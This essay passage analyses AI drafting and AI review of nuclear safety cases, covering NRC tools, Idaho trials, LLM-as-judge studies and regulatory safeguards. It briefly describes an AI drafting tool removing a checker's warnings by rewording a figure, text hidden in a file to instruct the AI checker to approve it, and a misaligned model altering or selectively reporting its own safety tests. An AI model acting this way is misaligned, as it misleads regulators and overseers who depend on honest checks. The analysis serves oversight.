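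Translating back into English did not always expose the mistake. Bloomfield gives the example of a verbless heading about a threat assessment. If the model takes it to mean that the assessment is adequate, when it means only that someone performed one, the English version will also contain the word "adequate", so the two versions will agree even though both are wrong. A safety case often depends on whether an assessment was adequate, not just on whether someone did it.

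The trial also showed where human authors should write more clearly, because claims that were hard for the model to translate tended to be vague or overloaded. Bloomfield's group also has software that builds an argument from a top-level claim, a description of the system, the available evidence and a set of general theories about what makes such systems safe. It can identify evidence that doesn't support any claim. Reviewers then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system, and Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting". This seems more promising than asking a chatbot for a finished chapter, though reviewers may find the theories hard to understand.

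The nuclear drafting trials of 2026 avoid some of the weaknesses that Graydon and Lehman criticised. The Idaho team used project documents for a real test facility, and safety analysts read the whole chapter instead of scoring its resemblance to a published answer. The newer models drafted one section well enough that it is now too strong to say there is "no evidence" that they can write parts of a safety document. But that section described structures and systems and did not have to argue that the plant was safe. Nobody has published a comparable test of a complete safety argument.

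Graydon and Lehman's more lasting objection is that engineers would have to check a machine's argument, which is a different task from writing one, and they found no study of how well engineers do it. They also ask how much a company can save "by automating away some typing" when thinking is the expensive part. They suggest comparing models with printed checklists, which enthusiasts tend not to do. If a model is useful because it has absorbed common patterns of argument and common defeaters, engineers might do just as well with a list of them. Research on automation bias gives some reason to expect trouble with checking, but no later trial has compared AI drafts, checklists and ordinary human drafting.

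### Accuracy figures that have aged

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that language models are too inaccurate for nuclear work, but some of their evidence is now dated. They cite a test by OpenAI in which its GPT-4o model and Anthropic's Claude each answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. OpenAI had chosen questions that an earlier model got wrong, and the models had to answer from memory, whereas a drafting tool works from documents. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search got 90 per cent of the same questions right.

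They compare the low scores with the 95 to 99 per cent reliability that they say nuclear systems need, but the two figures measure different things. A shutdown system with 99 per cent reliability works in 99 of 100 emergencies. In a draft with 99 correct statements out of 100, the remaining error may be a harmless slip in a reference or a leak limit nearly double the right value, so raising the accuracy of the text does not produce a matching rise in the safety of the plant.

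Guerra and Khlaaf wrote in November 2025 that newer models were hallucinating more. That was true of some reasoning models released that spring, but most later evidence suggests the opposite. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent citations, and both newer chatbots in the Idaho study got the leak limit right. Guerra and Khlaaf also write that OpenAI has conceded that hallucinations cannot be eliminated, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says they are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

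Other evidence they cite has held up better. In one medical study, small changes to the wording of questions cut models' accuracy by up to 38 per cent, and in the later tests on containment pressures, a slight rewording still caused the best model to make mistakes. The newer citation tests do not measure omissions or misread regulations, so their point about those also stands.

They were right that nobody had substantiated the promised savings at the time, though the Idaho analysts' estimate of the time saved now provides a little evidence. The objection about understanding doesn't depend on these figures. Even a perfectly accurate draft could leave an operator unable to explain its own plant, and the lack of errors would make that harder to notice.

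### The case for drafting tools

Advocates of AI drafting reply that engineers would understand their plants better if they spent less time on paperwork and more on analysis. Lloyd's Register, a British ship-classification company working with Microsoft on nuclear-powered shipping, says AI tools let licensing engineers produce drafts faster, "ready for review and refinement".

AI drafting would solve a problem that some of the strongest critics of safety cases have described. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend all their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. If a model wrote those arguments, the employees could spend that time inspecting the pipes. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years of work, and a few days with the maintainers would have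 been more useful than most of it.

Advocates also say that the tools find problems people miss. The Everstar tool, for example, flagged gaps and inconsistencies in its sources. An engineer who has to resolve a conflict between two documents learns something about the plant, so a tool that finds more conflicts could increase understanding, but only if it shows them to the engineer. If it picks one value without mentioning the conflict, the engineer loses a learning opportunity they would have had when drafting by hand.

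Bloomfield's experience suggests that the time saved may not be used as advocates expect. He had language models suggest defeaters for a reactor protection system and found the dialogue helpful, but warned that it could "displace actual thinking effort" and was "somewhat addictive". Reading a model's list of possible problems feels like analysis and can take hours.

Managers will also help decide how the saved hours are used. Suppose a chapter takes 400 hours, 250 for writing and 150 for analysis, and AI cuts the writing to 50 hours, including corrections. The company could put all 200 saved hours into analysis, more than doubling it. It could also leave the analysis at 150 hours and finish the chapter in half the time, which is the benefit vendors usually advertise. When the Nimrod's safety case was under way, the part of the ministry responsible for the aircraft was trying to cut its costs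 by 20 per cent in five years. It is hard to imagine it using the savings from faster drafting to send engineers to inspect the insulation.

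## Can regulators rely on AI to review what AI has written?

If companies use AI to write safety cases faster than regulators can read them, regulators could use AI to speed up their reviews. The NRC has begun to do this. Whether AI review makes up for lost human scrutiny depends more on whether it finds the errors that human reviewers miss than on how many errors it finds.

### What the NRC uses AI for

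The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists the reviews in which the agency wants to use AI, including power uprates, licence renewals, environmental reviews and advanced reactors that repeat an earlier design. These are sensible places to start because there are many similar cases for comparison. The agency also plans to use AI to summarise meetings, prepare inspections and write first drafts of documents.

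The NRC's main tool is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot launched in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to research precedents and compare documents, and the NRC is trying out its own tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) also lists plans for 2026 to use AI in acceptance reviews and to test AI agents.

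In March 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop that most of these uses were still pilots. The agency was also comparing OpenAI and Google models, but only on public data. Real applications contain confidential designs and calculations, so those tests leave out some of the material that reviewers most need to check.

Three months later Sall said AI was shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham's report. That may be true, but the NRC doesn't appear to have published a comparison of reviews with and without the tools. It also made other changes at the same time, any of which could have shortened reviews without AI. Staff now draft parts of the safety evaluation early in the review, and managers have cut their estimates of each review's length and cost by at least 15 per cent. The agency also reorganised in June.

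Faster reviews would not show that the tools work well, since reviewers can also save time by checking less. In its strategic plan, the NRC promises performance indicators in seven areas, such as productivity, staff skills and public confidence, but the accuracy of reviews is not one of them. The NRC could therefore meet all its AI goals without learning whether its reviewers were catching more or fewer errors.

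Using AI to write the first draft of a safety evaluation could hide a reviewer's reliance on the applicant. In 2007 auditors found matching wording that showed NRC reviewers had copied passages from licence renewal applications. A chatbot asked to draft the same passages from an application would probably paraphrase them. The NRC's finding would still rest on the company's claims, but comparing the two texts would no longer reveal this.

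### AI agents that check drafts

After the Everstar demonstration, the Department of Energy announced that an AI agent would compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance to confirm that they were ready to submit to the regulator. The Department is also developing a way to give the drafting tool's work a confidence score. Another priority is a tool to record discrepancies and track how people resolve them, according to Nuclear News.

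The discrepancy tool is probably the more valuable of these for safety. NRC guidance describes what a chapter on the containment should cover and which methods are acceptable, but it doesn't give a particular plant's leak limit, so a draft with the wrong limit could still match the guidance. To find the mistake, the agent would also have to compare the draft with the design documents.

Argonne National Laboratory has had AI agents act for both the applicant and the regulator. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a mock Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review of software that detects faults in a sodium purification system. The applicant's agent could search technical specifications and test data, while the regulator's agent could search NRC documents. They exchanged questions and answers through a central program that kept a permanent record.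 If an exchange exposed a substantive gap, the regulator's agent began a formal request for additional information.

Most of these exchanges are routine, which is the reason for automating them. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports that, across more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor cases, 95 per cent of interactions raised no issue that blocked the review. Dave estimates that agents could cut review time by 65 per cent and labour by up to 77 per cent.

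But nobody knows beforehand which questions belong to the other 5 per cent. Suppose a review involves 100 exchanges, five of them serious, and the agents treat one of those five as routine. They would handle 99 exchanges correctly but treat one serious problem as settled. The NRC would also lose the chance that a human reviewer, asking a routine question about a valve, might notice something odd in the answer.

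Dave's cost comparison is less convincing. It contrasts NuScale's $500 million and seven years with $28 million and 15 months. Most of NuScale's effort went into design, calculation and testing, so faster questions and answers can't account for most of the difference.

### Language models as judges of safety cases

There is little published evidence on how well AI reviews safety arguments. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the largest test, examined how well four models review four published safety cases, including one for a pump that gives patients painkillers and one for the part of a self-driving car that predicts where other vehicles will go. Human developers had written all four cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw a safety case as a diagram of claims, arguments and evidence. The models reviewed text versions of these diagrams.

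Each model reviewed each case on four criteria: whether the evidence connects to the claims, whether the structure follows the rules, whether the text is clear and complete, and whether the argument withstands criticism. The researchers tried three kinds of instruction and ran everything five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of them scored the reviews by hand. The table shows how useful the reviews were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), when the models had step-by-step instructions and an example to follow.

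| Model | Evidence and claims | Structure | Clarity and completeness | Criticism of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

Three of the four models were clearly most useful on structure, which requires the least knowledge of the system. Even the best model scored only in the middle of the scale on criticism of the argument, which matters most for safety.

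The safety case for the painkiller pump claimed that the designers had dealt with the danger of an overdose, but offered no evidence. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested test results that could fill the gap. The case gave the same label, G3, to that claim and to one about underdosing. Gemini reported that both claims lacked evidence, although the one about underdosing had plenty. A reviewer who trusted Gemini would have asked the company for evidence it had already supplied.

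All four models sometimes invented problems, and all missed some duplicate labels and unsupported claims. They also criticised the cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers had not given them. A regulator could avoid that by supplying the documents, but it may not have them, because an applicant often keeps the detailed calculations in its own files.

The models also graded the cases themselves. Their average grades were similar, but they agreed on individual cases little more than they would by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Most grades fell near the middle, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Even so, a regulator couldn't treat such a grade as a measurement, because a company might pass with one model and fail with another.

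Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the models' reviews. They had no answer key, so they could not calculate what share of the real faults each model missed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones would probably find more of the duplicates and invent fewer problems, but there seems to be no comparable test of them on safety cases.

### Asking a model for objections

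A reviewer can also ask a model for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two cases for which people had already listed 123 defeaters. One case covered the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other a small drone's battery. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no description of the system. It fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched over a third and missed 17.

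Many of the 17 questioned an assumption behind the claim. The collider's protection system monitors for the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since the system could mistake another signal of similar frequency for it. The model's output didn't question the choice of signal and instead covered ways the equipment might fail. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar unspoken assumption about the valve light.

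The model also identified five plausible problems that the drone's analysts had overlooked. One was that birds might attack the drone and force it to keep dodging until the battery ran low, which does happen. Some of its other suggestions were far-fetched, such as budget constraints. The researchers did not count the useless suggestions, so the test doesn't show how much time a reviewer would spend sorting them.

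It also can't show which hazards both the model and the people missed, because the model was scored against the human list.

Sorting the suggestions is hard. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two people had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it identified a flaw, located it and explained why it mattered. For the explanations in the cruise control case, they gave the same score to 42 out of 75, when about 43 matches would be expected by chance.

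The researchers trained a program to do the scoring instead, and report an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1. That figure seems to count a match with either person, which is easier to achieve when the two disagree. Against one person at a time, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It was also much more generous than they were, giving full marks for the explanation to 40 of 42 disputed cruise control defeaters. The two people gave full marks to 27 and 22. With so few defeaters marked down, using the program as a filter would save a reviewer very little time.

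### When the checker misses the same errors

None of these studies measured whether AI finds the errors that a human reviewer overlooks, which matters more than its overall accuracy. Suppose an application contains 100 errors, of which a human reviewer misses 40 and an AI misses 30. If their mistakes are independent, the AI catches 28 of the 40 errors the human missed, and 12 get past both.

Now suppose that the AI finds all 60 errors that the human found but misses 80 per cent of the other 40, so 32 errors get past both. The AI misses 32 errors overall instead of 30, but it catches only 8 of the errors the human missed, down from 28. A vendor that tested the two tools separately from human reviewers would report almost the same accuracy for both.

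Human reviewers and AI could easily make the same errors, because both work from the applicant's documents. If a design file contains an outdated leak limit, both will confirm that the application matches the file.

The overlap is likely to be larger when one AI checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were general test questions, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to licensing. But the findings suggest that buying a checker from a different supplier gives less protection than it seems, and that better models may not solve the problem. The safety case reviews partly fit this pattern,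 since the four models gave different grades but all had trouble with duplicates and unsupported claims.

Models may also overrate their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scoring summaries of news articles tended to rate their own higher than others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the preference grew stronger. The study used GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old, and judging the quality of a summary is different from comparing a number with its source. The effect should matter most where the checker must decide whether an argument is convincing.

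The Idaho drafting test is a small example from nuclear work. One agent wrote and another reviewed, both running on GPT-4o, and the invented leak limit still ended up in the draft. This shows that a reviewing agent can miss even an error that a direct comparison with the design document would expose. It doesn't prove that the shared model was at fault, because the reviewing agent may have lacked the right page of that document.

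An applicant and the NRC could already end up using closely related models. The Microsoft tool in the Idaho test ran on an OpenAI model, and so does SimplifAI.

### Writing for a known checker

A checker also becomes less informative once applicants can use it themselves. Suppose a report has 20 errors, and the regulator's AI can detect 14 of them. If the applicant has never used that AI, the regulator will see 14 warnings and know that the work was careless. If the applicant runs the same AI first and corrects everything it flags, the regulator will see no warnings. The report is better, with 6 errors instead of 20, but the AI cannot detect those 6, so the regulator learns almost nothing about them from the clean result.

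The company has done nothing wrong here, and a regulator might even encourage the practice, just as teachers encourage students to use a spellchecker. The danger is that the regulator then treats the clean result as a reason to read less.

A company could also remove the warning without correcting the error. If the checker flags a leak rate of 0.12 per cent a day because it exceeds the limit of 0.1, the writer can replace the number with "within the allowable range", which leaves the checker no figure to compare with the limit. An AI drafting tool instructed to revise until the warnings disappear might make the same change without anyone intending it. A dishonest applicant could go further and hide text in the file instructing the checker to approve it, but this would leave evidence of fraud.

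Keeping the AI checker secret would make it harder for applicants to tune their safety cases to it. But applicants have a reasonable claim to know what the regulator expects, and a company that files many requests could learn a good deal about the checker from the regulator's questions.

### Matching numbers and missing hazards

AI review works best when the answer is already in the documents. For example, AI can collect every mention of the containment's leak limit, convert the units and list the ones that disagree. It can also check whether a cited report exists, whether the edition is current and whether the cited page contains the number. People do these checks badly because the work is dull and mismatches are rare.

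Ordinary software should do as much of this checking as possible. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicate labels in the pump's safety case on one run, but the models Yu and colleagues tested reliably found only about half the duplicates. A short conventional program would find every identical label every time. The language model is useful for the earlier step of recognising that "0.1 per cent a day" and "one part in a thousand every 24 hours" are the same limit. A conventional program can then do the comparison.

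A missing hazard is much harder to find. If an application never considers that a power cut could stop the containment sprays, its numbers may still all agree. To find the omission, the AI has to draw on information about how such plants fail, identify that this plant's sprays need electricity, and detect that the application doesn't address losing it. The bird attack shows that a model can sometimes supply an idea that people missed, but a reviewer has no way to tell whether the model's list is complete.

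This difference could mislead a reviewer about how much the tool has helped. Suppose an application has 90 mismatched numbers and 10 missing hazards. Working alone, the reviewer finds 60 per cent of each, which leaves 36 mismatches and 4 hazards. She then gets an AI that finds 95 per cent of the mismatches but only 10 per cent of the hazards. If automation bias makes her less careful, and she finds only 20 per cent of what the AI misses, about 4 mismatches and 7 hazards remain. The total number of remaining errors falls from 40 to about 11, but the number of overlooked hazards rises from 4 to about 7.

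If she instead leaves the numbers to the AI and spends the saved time looking for hazards, she might find 80 per cent of those the AI missed. About 4 or 5 mismatches and 2 hazards would remain. These figures are invented, but whether the tool makes the plant safer or less safe depends on how the reviewer uses her time. An agency that measures only her speed would not see the difference.

### AI developers that assess their own models

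Companies that develop AI face an unusual form of this problem, because the model being assessed can help with the assessment. They usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes its abilities and the risks they tested for. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) discloses that staff, under time pressure, used the new model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. The company also uses Claude models to question new versions and score their answers.

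Regulators have good reasons to use AI in their reviews. A strong model can read thousands of test conversations that staff would never have time for, and it may find faults in the testing software that staff would miss. If staff would otherwise rush through a small sample, the model's help could make the assessment more thorough.

The usual problem of shared errors becomes more serious when the same model takes and scores a test. If a model gives a dangerous answer because it misclassifies the answer as harmless, it will probably make the same mistake when scoring it. This can happen without any hidden motive, and the published score would look reassuring.

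A model with a hidden motive would be worse, because it could alter the test or describe the results selectively. A reactor cannot do this to its own safety analysis report. The developer also has a conflict of interest, since it wants to release the model and decides how closely its staff check the model's work. Using another company's model as the judge would remove the most direct conflict, though the two models might still share some errors.

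A safety case that a model drafts about itself can still be correct despite the conflict of interest. But the model's analysis is only as reliable as the model, so it is weak evidence about whether the model can be trusted.

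## What can regulators do to keep their scrutiny from weakening?

AI checking tools can catch mismatched numbers, but regulators need other ways to deal with missing hazards, reports of work that nobody did, and engineers who don't understand their own plant. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on safety cases, so the argument for most of them rests on how they should work.

### What regulators say about AI-written applications

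No nuclear regulator appears to have published detailed rules for applications that AI helped to write. ONR comes closest, as it expects safety case authors to be open about where and how they used AI.

ONR and the NRC also wrote *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC). The three agencies state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. It deals mainly with AI inside nuclear plants, such as a system that advises control-room operators, but some of it also applies to drafting safety cases. The agencies sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could cause and how independently the system operates. One category covers tools whose output people can check before acting on it, but whose undetected errors could seriously affect safety. The agencies' example is a tool that helps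 design safety systems, and an AI that drafts a safety analysis report arguably belongs in the same category.

For such tools, CNSC, ONR and NRC write that "a robust verification process is required for any outputs". They also warn that people may come to trust a system so completely that they stop verifying it. They do not explain how a company could show a regulator that its engineers actually checked a draft.

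The NRC has since looked for gaps in its own rules. Southwest Research Institute examined more than 500 of the agency's regulatory guides in 2024 and found potential gaps in 71. According to Nuclear Engineering International, one concerned language models that write radiation safety reports, because some guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. The NRC considers its framework generally sufficient for AI and in need of clarification only in places.

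An NRC working group then weighed nine ways to fill the gaps and preferred various kinds of new guidance to new regulations or no change. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, observed that without guidance both applicants and evaluators find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete. But the group's examples of where to start were plant monitoring and cybersecurity, not writing applications.

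NRC staff know that companies want to draft with AI. Speakers from Microsoft, Everstar and Idaho National Laboratory discussed this at agency events in September 2025 and March 2026, according to the agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. But NRC's list of achievements in November 2026 included no guidance on AI-written applications. The list is on its *Super Intelligence* page, named with the term a September executive order introduced for AI. In April, according to Nuclear News, the Department of Energy's drafting team was seeking a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing, but neither side seems to have announced one since. In Britain, the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, has called for a similar joint group and for guidance on using generative AI in safety cases.

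The general duties apply in the meantime. A company that leaves an AI's false statement in its application breaks the NRC's rule on complete and accurate information, just as it would if an engineer had written it, but the rule doesn't help a reviewer find the statement.

### Before the review begins

Rejecting a poor application takes the least work at the acceptance review. That review now checks mainly for completeness, which a language model can easily supply. NRC staff could also test the application's substance by picking 50 statements at random and asking the applicant to produce the evidence for each within a day. At six minutes each, the checks would take about five hours. If 5 per cent of the statements have no support, the sample has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 20 statements in 10,000 are wrong, the chance is about 10 per cent. The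 test would expose a draft that nobody had checked, but would usually miss isolated mistakes in careful work.

Staff would need to decide beforehand how many failures justify sending an application back. Otherwise they will be tempted to accept it on a promise of corrections, especially when the government wants quick results. Acceptance also doesn't establish that the analysis is adequate. The NRC accepted Oklo's application at this stage and later refused it.

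In May 2026, British regulators strengthened the entry criteria for their assessment of new reactor designs and set a two-year target for the process, according to LNB News' *ONR, EA and NRW streamline new reactor approvals* (2026). The combination makes sense because a regulator can more safely promise a quick review if it can turn away unfinished designs. It is too early to know whether the regulators will enforce the criteria when a company with political support fails to meet them.

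#### Disclosure

Requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI takes very little effort, but a general statement is of little use to a reviewer. For example, in its own consultation on new safety assessment principles, ONR (2026) acknowledges that it used AI to improve the drafting, "with human oversight". That openness is commendable, but a reader can't tell which principles AI reworded or how anyone checked that their meaning hadn't changed.

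A more useful disclosure in an application would name the tool and its search settings for each chapter, list the documents it could search, and identify the engineer who compared the draft with those documents, so that the reviewer has someone to question. The Idaho trials suggest that the search settings matter almost as much as the model.

Companies will be reluctant to disclose much about their use of AI if disclosure brings extra questions. And if nearly every applicant uses AI, knowing that one of them does won't help the NRC decide where to look. No study seems to have measured whether disclosure improves a regulator's review.

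#### Page limits and fees

Some regulators and governments already want shorter safety cases for other reasons. ONR replaced two of its guides with one after a British government taskforce called for an end to duplication and complexity. A regulator could go further and limit how much applicants submit. arXiv capped the number of papers per person, but a nuclear regulator would need to cap pages, because a single application can be very long.

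A limit of, say, 300 pages for the main safety argument would force an applicant to decide which hazards matter most, but the applicant could still move everything else into supporting files. A cap on NuScale's application would not have reduced its two million pages of supporting material. A strict limit also gives a company an excuse for leaving out an awkward hazard. Under ONR's more flexible draft principles, the depth of a justification should grow with the risk. This is fairer to unusual designs, but someone must judge the risk before deciding how long the document should be.

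Regulators can discourage padding without limiting length by charging applicants for each hour of review. If a regulator charges $300 an hour and each extra page takes half an hour to review, an applicant that adds 10,000 pages pays another $1.5 million. The NRC aims to recover nearly all its costs from fees, according to PolicyRisk's *AI to Revolutionize Medical Isotopes?*, but its new fee caps weaken this deterrent.

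Even without caps on fees, the NRC still has to find people to do the reviews that fees pay for. Reviewing those 10,000 pages would take 5,000 hours, more than a year's work for three specialists. An applicant could generate the pages in a few days, while the NRC might need many months to find one experienced accident analyst. It can hire contractors or borrow staff from national laboratories, though at least one of these, Idaho National Laboratory, has also helped develop the drafting tools.

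### A source for every statement

Reviewers spend much of their time tracing an applicant's statements to their sources. A provenance record shortens that search by attaching the source to the statement. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, describes a drafting system they built around such records at Idaho National Laboratory. They call each record an "evidence contract".

The system splits the source documents at their headings, so that a passage about coolant flow stays whole, and treats each table and figure as a separate piece. Every piece gets a record of the document's name, the page and section, the time the system read it, and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the content, and changing even one digit of the content produces a different code. The record stays with the piece through to the draft. If the draft gives the containment's leak limit as 0.1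 per cent a day, a reviewer can go straight to the table row that the number came from. If someone has changed that row since, the hash will no longer match.

The drafting then works as follows:

1. The system labels each document as active, superseded or reference. "Reference" means outside material such as a regulator's guide. It turns to superseded documents only when the active ones hold too little evidence.
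2. Before any writing starts, it compares the evidence it has found with the topics that the section must cover, and warns the engineer about topics with none.
3. The language model receives only the selected evidence. It must cite a piece of it for every factual claim and insert a marker wherever information is missing.
4. Another program flags sentences whose meaning is not close to any of the evidence. A second language model can then examine the flagged sentences.
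5. When all the sections are ready, a scanner looks for numbers that differ between them.

The team tried this on a safety analysis report for a teaching reactor at Idaho State University, which produces about 5 watts. The system drafted 47 sections from roughly 140 documents in about 90 minutes. It marked 201 pieces of missing information in 28 of the sections and found three conflicts between chapters, including one about the reactor's rated power. Mandelli and colleagues point out that a person drafting the report by hand might have worded it so smoothly that nobody noticed the gaps.

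The first draft also contained four critical factual errors and six unsupported claims about systems that the reactor doesn't have. It described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched fuel. That description came from general NRC guidance for other types of reactor, which the search had found. A provenance record would have shown a reviewer that the claim came from a general guide, though it would not have prevented the error, because the statement had a genuine source. A simple program could flag every claim about this reactor that comes from a general guide.

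The team corrected the instructions for nine sections, redrafted those sections and reported that no unsupported claims remained. The developers did this count themselves, and the safety case was for a tiny reactor. A commercial plant has far more documents, and many more of them contradict one another.

Some of the safeguards also look weak against the errors that matter most. The program that flags doubtful sentences compares their general meaning with the evidence. A sentence that gives a leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500 would probably pass, because every other word matches the source. An exact comparison of the numbers would catch it. The system also counts a topic as covered once the best evidence reaches a similarity score of 0.40 for the description of a system, but only 0.20 for the result of an analysis. It therefore accepts the loosest match where safety is most likely to depend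 on the evidence, though there may be a technical reason, since results often use different words from the topic heading.

The Idaho system produces one version with citations and a clean version without them, so the benefit to the NRC depends on what the applicant submits. If a company fills the gaps and submits only the clean version, the reviewer is no better off than before. The NRC would have to require the cited version and a list of the gaps, with an explanation of how engineers closed each one.

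A rule requiring provenance records would take little effort to follow for a company with a suitable drafting tool, because the software creates the records. Engineers who write by hand would have to compile them, so the rule could push careful small teams towards AI. The records also can't show that a source is right. For example, a leak test that engineers ran just after servicing the valves would have a perfect provenance record, but it might understate normal leakage. Mandelli and colleagues aim to make doubtful statements visible and don't promise to eliminate them.

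### Numbers that software can check

Applicants could also submit their important numbers in a machine-readable table that gives each number's name, value, unit, design revision and source. A conventional program could then compare every chapter with the table. This is difficult without an agreed format. The Idaho scanner, for example, compares values as text, so it treats 500 pounds per square inch and 3.45 megapascals as a conflict although they are the same pressure. If it produces hundreds of such false alarms, engineers will stop reading them.

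The Department of Energy's team expects document standards to change so that AI can read and cite source documents properly. World Nuclear News' *Revolutionising nuclear safety documentation* goes further and proposes turning safety documents into a network. If a new test showed that radiation had weakened a type of steel, software would find every system that relies on that steel. Engineers could also ask how using a crane twice as often would affect its safety claims. This would help with late design changes.

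If an engineer enters the wrong leak limit in a shared table, the same wrong limit will appear in every chapter. Reviewers should therefore check the table with particular care against the original calculations and tests.

### Checking the riskiest claims

In the earlier example, a report has 10,000 statements and 20 errors, and a reviewer makes 500 checks and notices 80 per cent of the errors she meets. Suppose that 2,000 of the statements are significant for safety and contain 4 of the 20 errors. If she samples at random, about 100 of her checks fall on those statements, and she has an 85 per cent chance (0.96⁴) of finding none of the four errors. If she puts all 500 checks there, she examines a quarter of the significant statements, and the chance falls to 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

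| Checks on the 2,000 significant statements | Checks on the other 8,000 | Chance of finding none of the 4 significant errors | Chance of finding none of the other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 85% | 52% |
| 400 | 100 | 50% | 85% |
| 500 | 0 | 41% | 100% |

This takes no extra time, and regulators already do a good deal of it. NRC staff have developed a risk-based approach to the many power uprate requests they expect, according to *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a paper from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade body. But the benefit depends on ranking the statements correctly, and before Three Mile Island few reviewers would have ranked the wiring of an indicator light near the top.

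Applicants also influence the ranking, because the regulator often bases it on their calculations. ONR proposes "Regulatory Focus Levels", below which it would not normally spend time seeking further improvements. For people living near a site, the level in normal operation would be 0.1 millisieverts a year, compared with an objective of 0.02 in the old principles. It is reasonable not to argue over tiny doses, but if an AI draft gave the dose as 0.05 when the calculation gives 0.5, the mistake itself would lead inspectors to pass over the subject. Regulators therefore need to start by checking any numbers they use to decide how closely to look.

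Applicants may also learn which claims reviewers always check, and neglect the others. The middle row of the table is a sensible compromise. It gives up some of the gain in catching significant errors but keeps a small random sample, so that reviewers might check any part of the document.

### Recalculating and asking

The NRC can use confirmatory analysis to find errors in a source, which its staff would miss if they only compared statements with that source. For example, staff could obtain the raw pressure and temperature readings from the containment test and work out the leak rate themselves. They would find out if the report had misstated the result, or if nobody had run the test, because then there would be no readings to send. The AI draft for the Farley plant described loads as acceptable when nobody had calculated them. Staff would have discovered this as soon as they asked for the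 calculation files.

Large calculations can take specialists weeks, so staff can repeat only a few. When they do, they should take some inputs from original drawings and test records instead of the applicant's description of the plant. The NRC doesn't appear to publish how often its own calculations contradict an applicant's. That figure would help the agency decide how many calculations to run.

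Staff could also question the applicant's engineers in person and have them answer without the drafting tool. They might pick ten claims from the safety case and ask where each came from, what it assumes and what would change it. An engineer who understands the containment should be able to explain why its leak limit is 0.1 per cent, and roughly what would happen to the dose if the sprays lost power. She should be free to consult the plant's drawings and calculations, since the purpose is to test her understanding.

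This deals most directly with Guerra and Khlaaf's objection that AI drafting separates the people who run a plant from the reasoning about its safety. It would also have revealed that hardly anyone at the Nimrod aircraft's base had heard of its safety case. British inspectors already have grounds to ask such questions, because ONR expects the owner of a safety case to understand its assumptions and limits.

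Interviewing a company's staff about ten claims might take two reviewers a day, plus preparation. Interviews could favour a fluent speaker over a better engineer who is nervous. A company could also send its one expert to every meeting, so the NRC should choose whom to question and include people who will operate and maintain the plant. Nobody seems to have tested whether performance in these interviews predicts errors in a safety case. The NRC could test this at little expense by adding interviews to audits it already holds and recording which answers led to corrections.

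### Planted errors

A regulator can't tell from its own records how many errors its reviewers overlook. It could find out by planting some. Someone outside the review team would put known errors into a copy of an application and count how many the reviewers report. Suppose they find 8 of 20 planted errors and also 6 real ones. They are catching about 40 per cent, so the estimated number of real errors is

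real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found = 6 × 20 ÷ 8 = 15

and about 9 remain. The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 19 and 64 per cent, which puts the number of real errors between about 9 and 31.

Measuring scrutiny with planted errors also assumes that they are as hard to find as real ones. A changed digit is easy to insert and fairly easy to spot. To imitate a missing hazard, a specialist who knows the plant must remove every trace of it from several chapters. If the NRC planted only changed digits, the results would overstate how well its reviewers find real errors.

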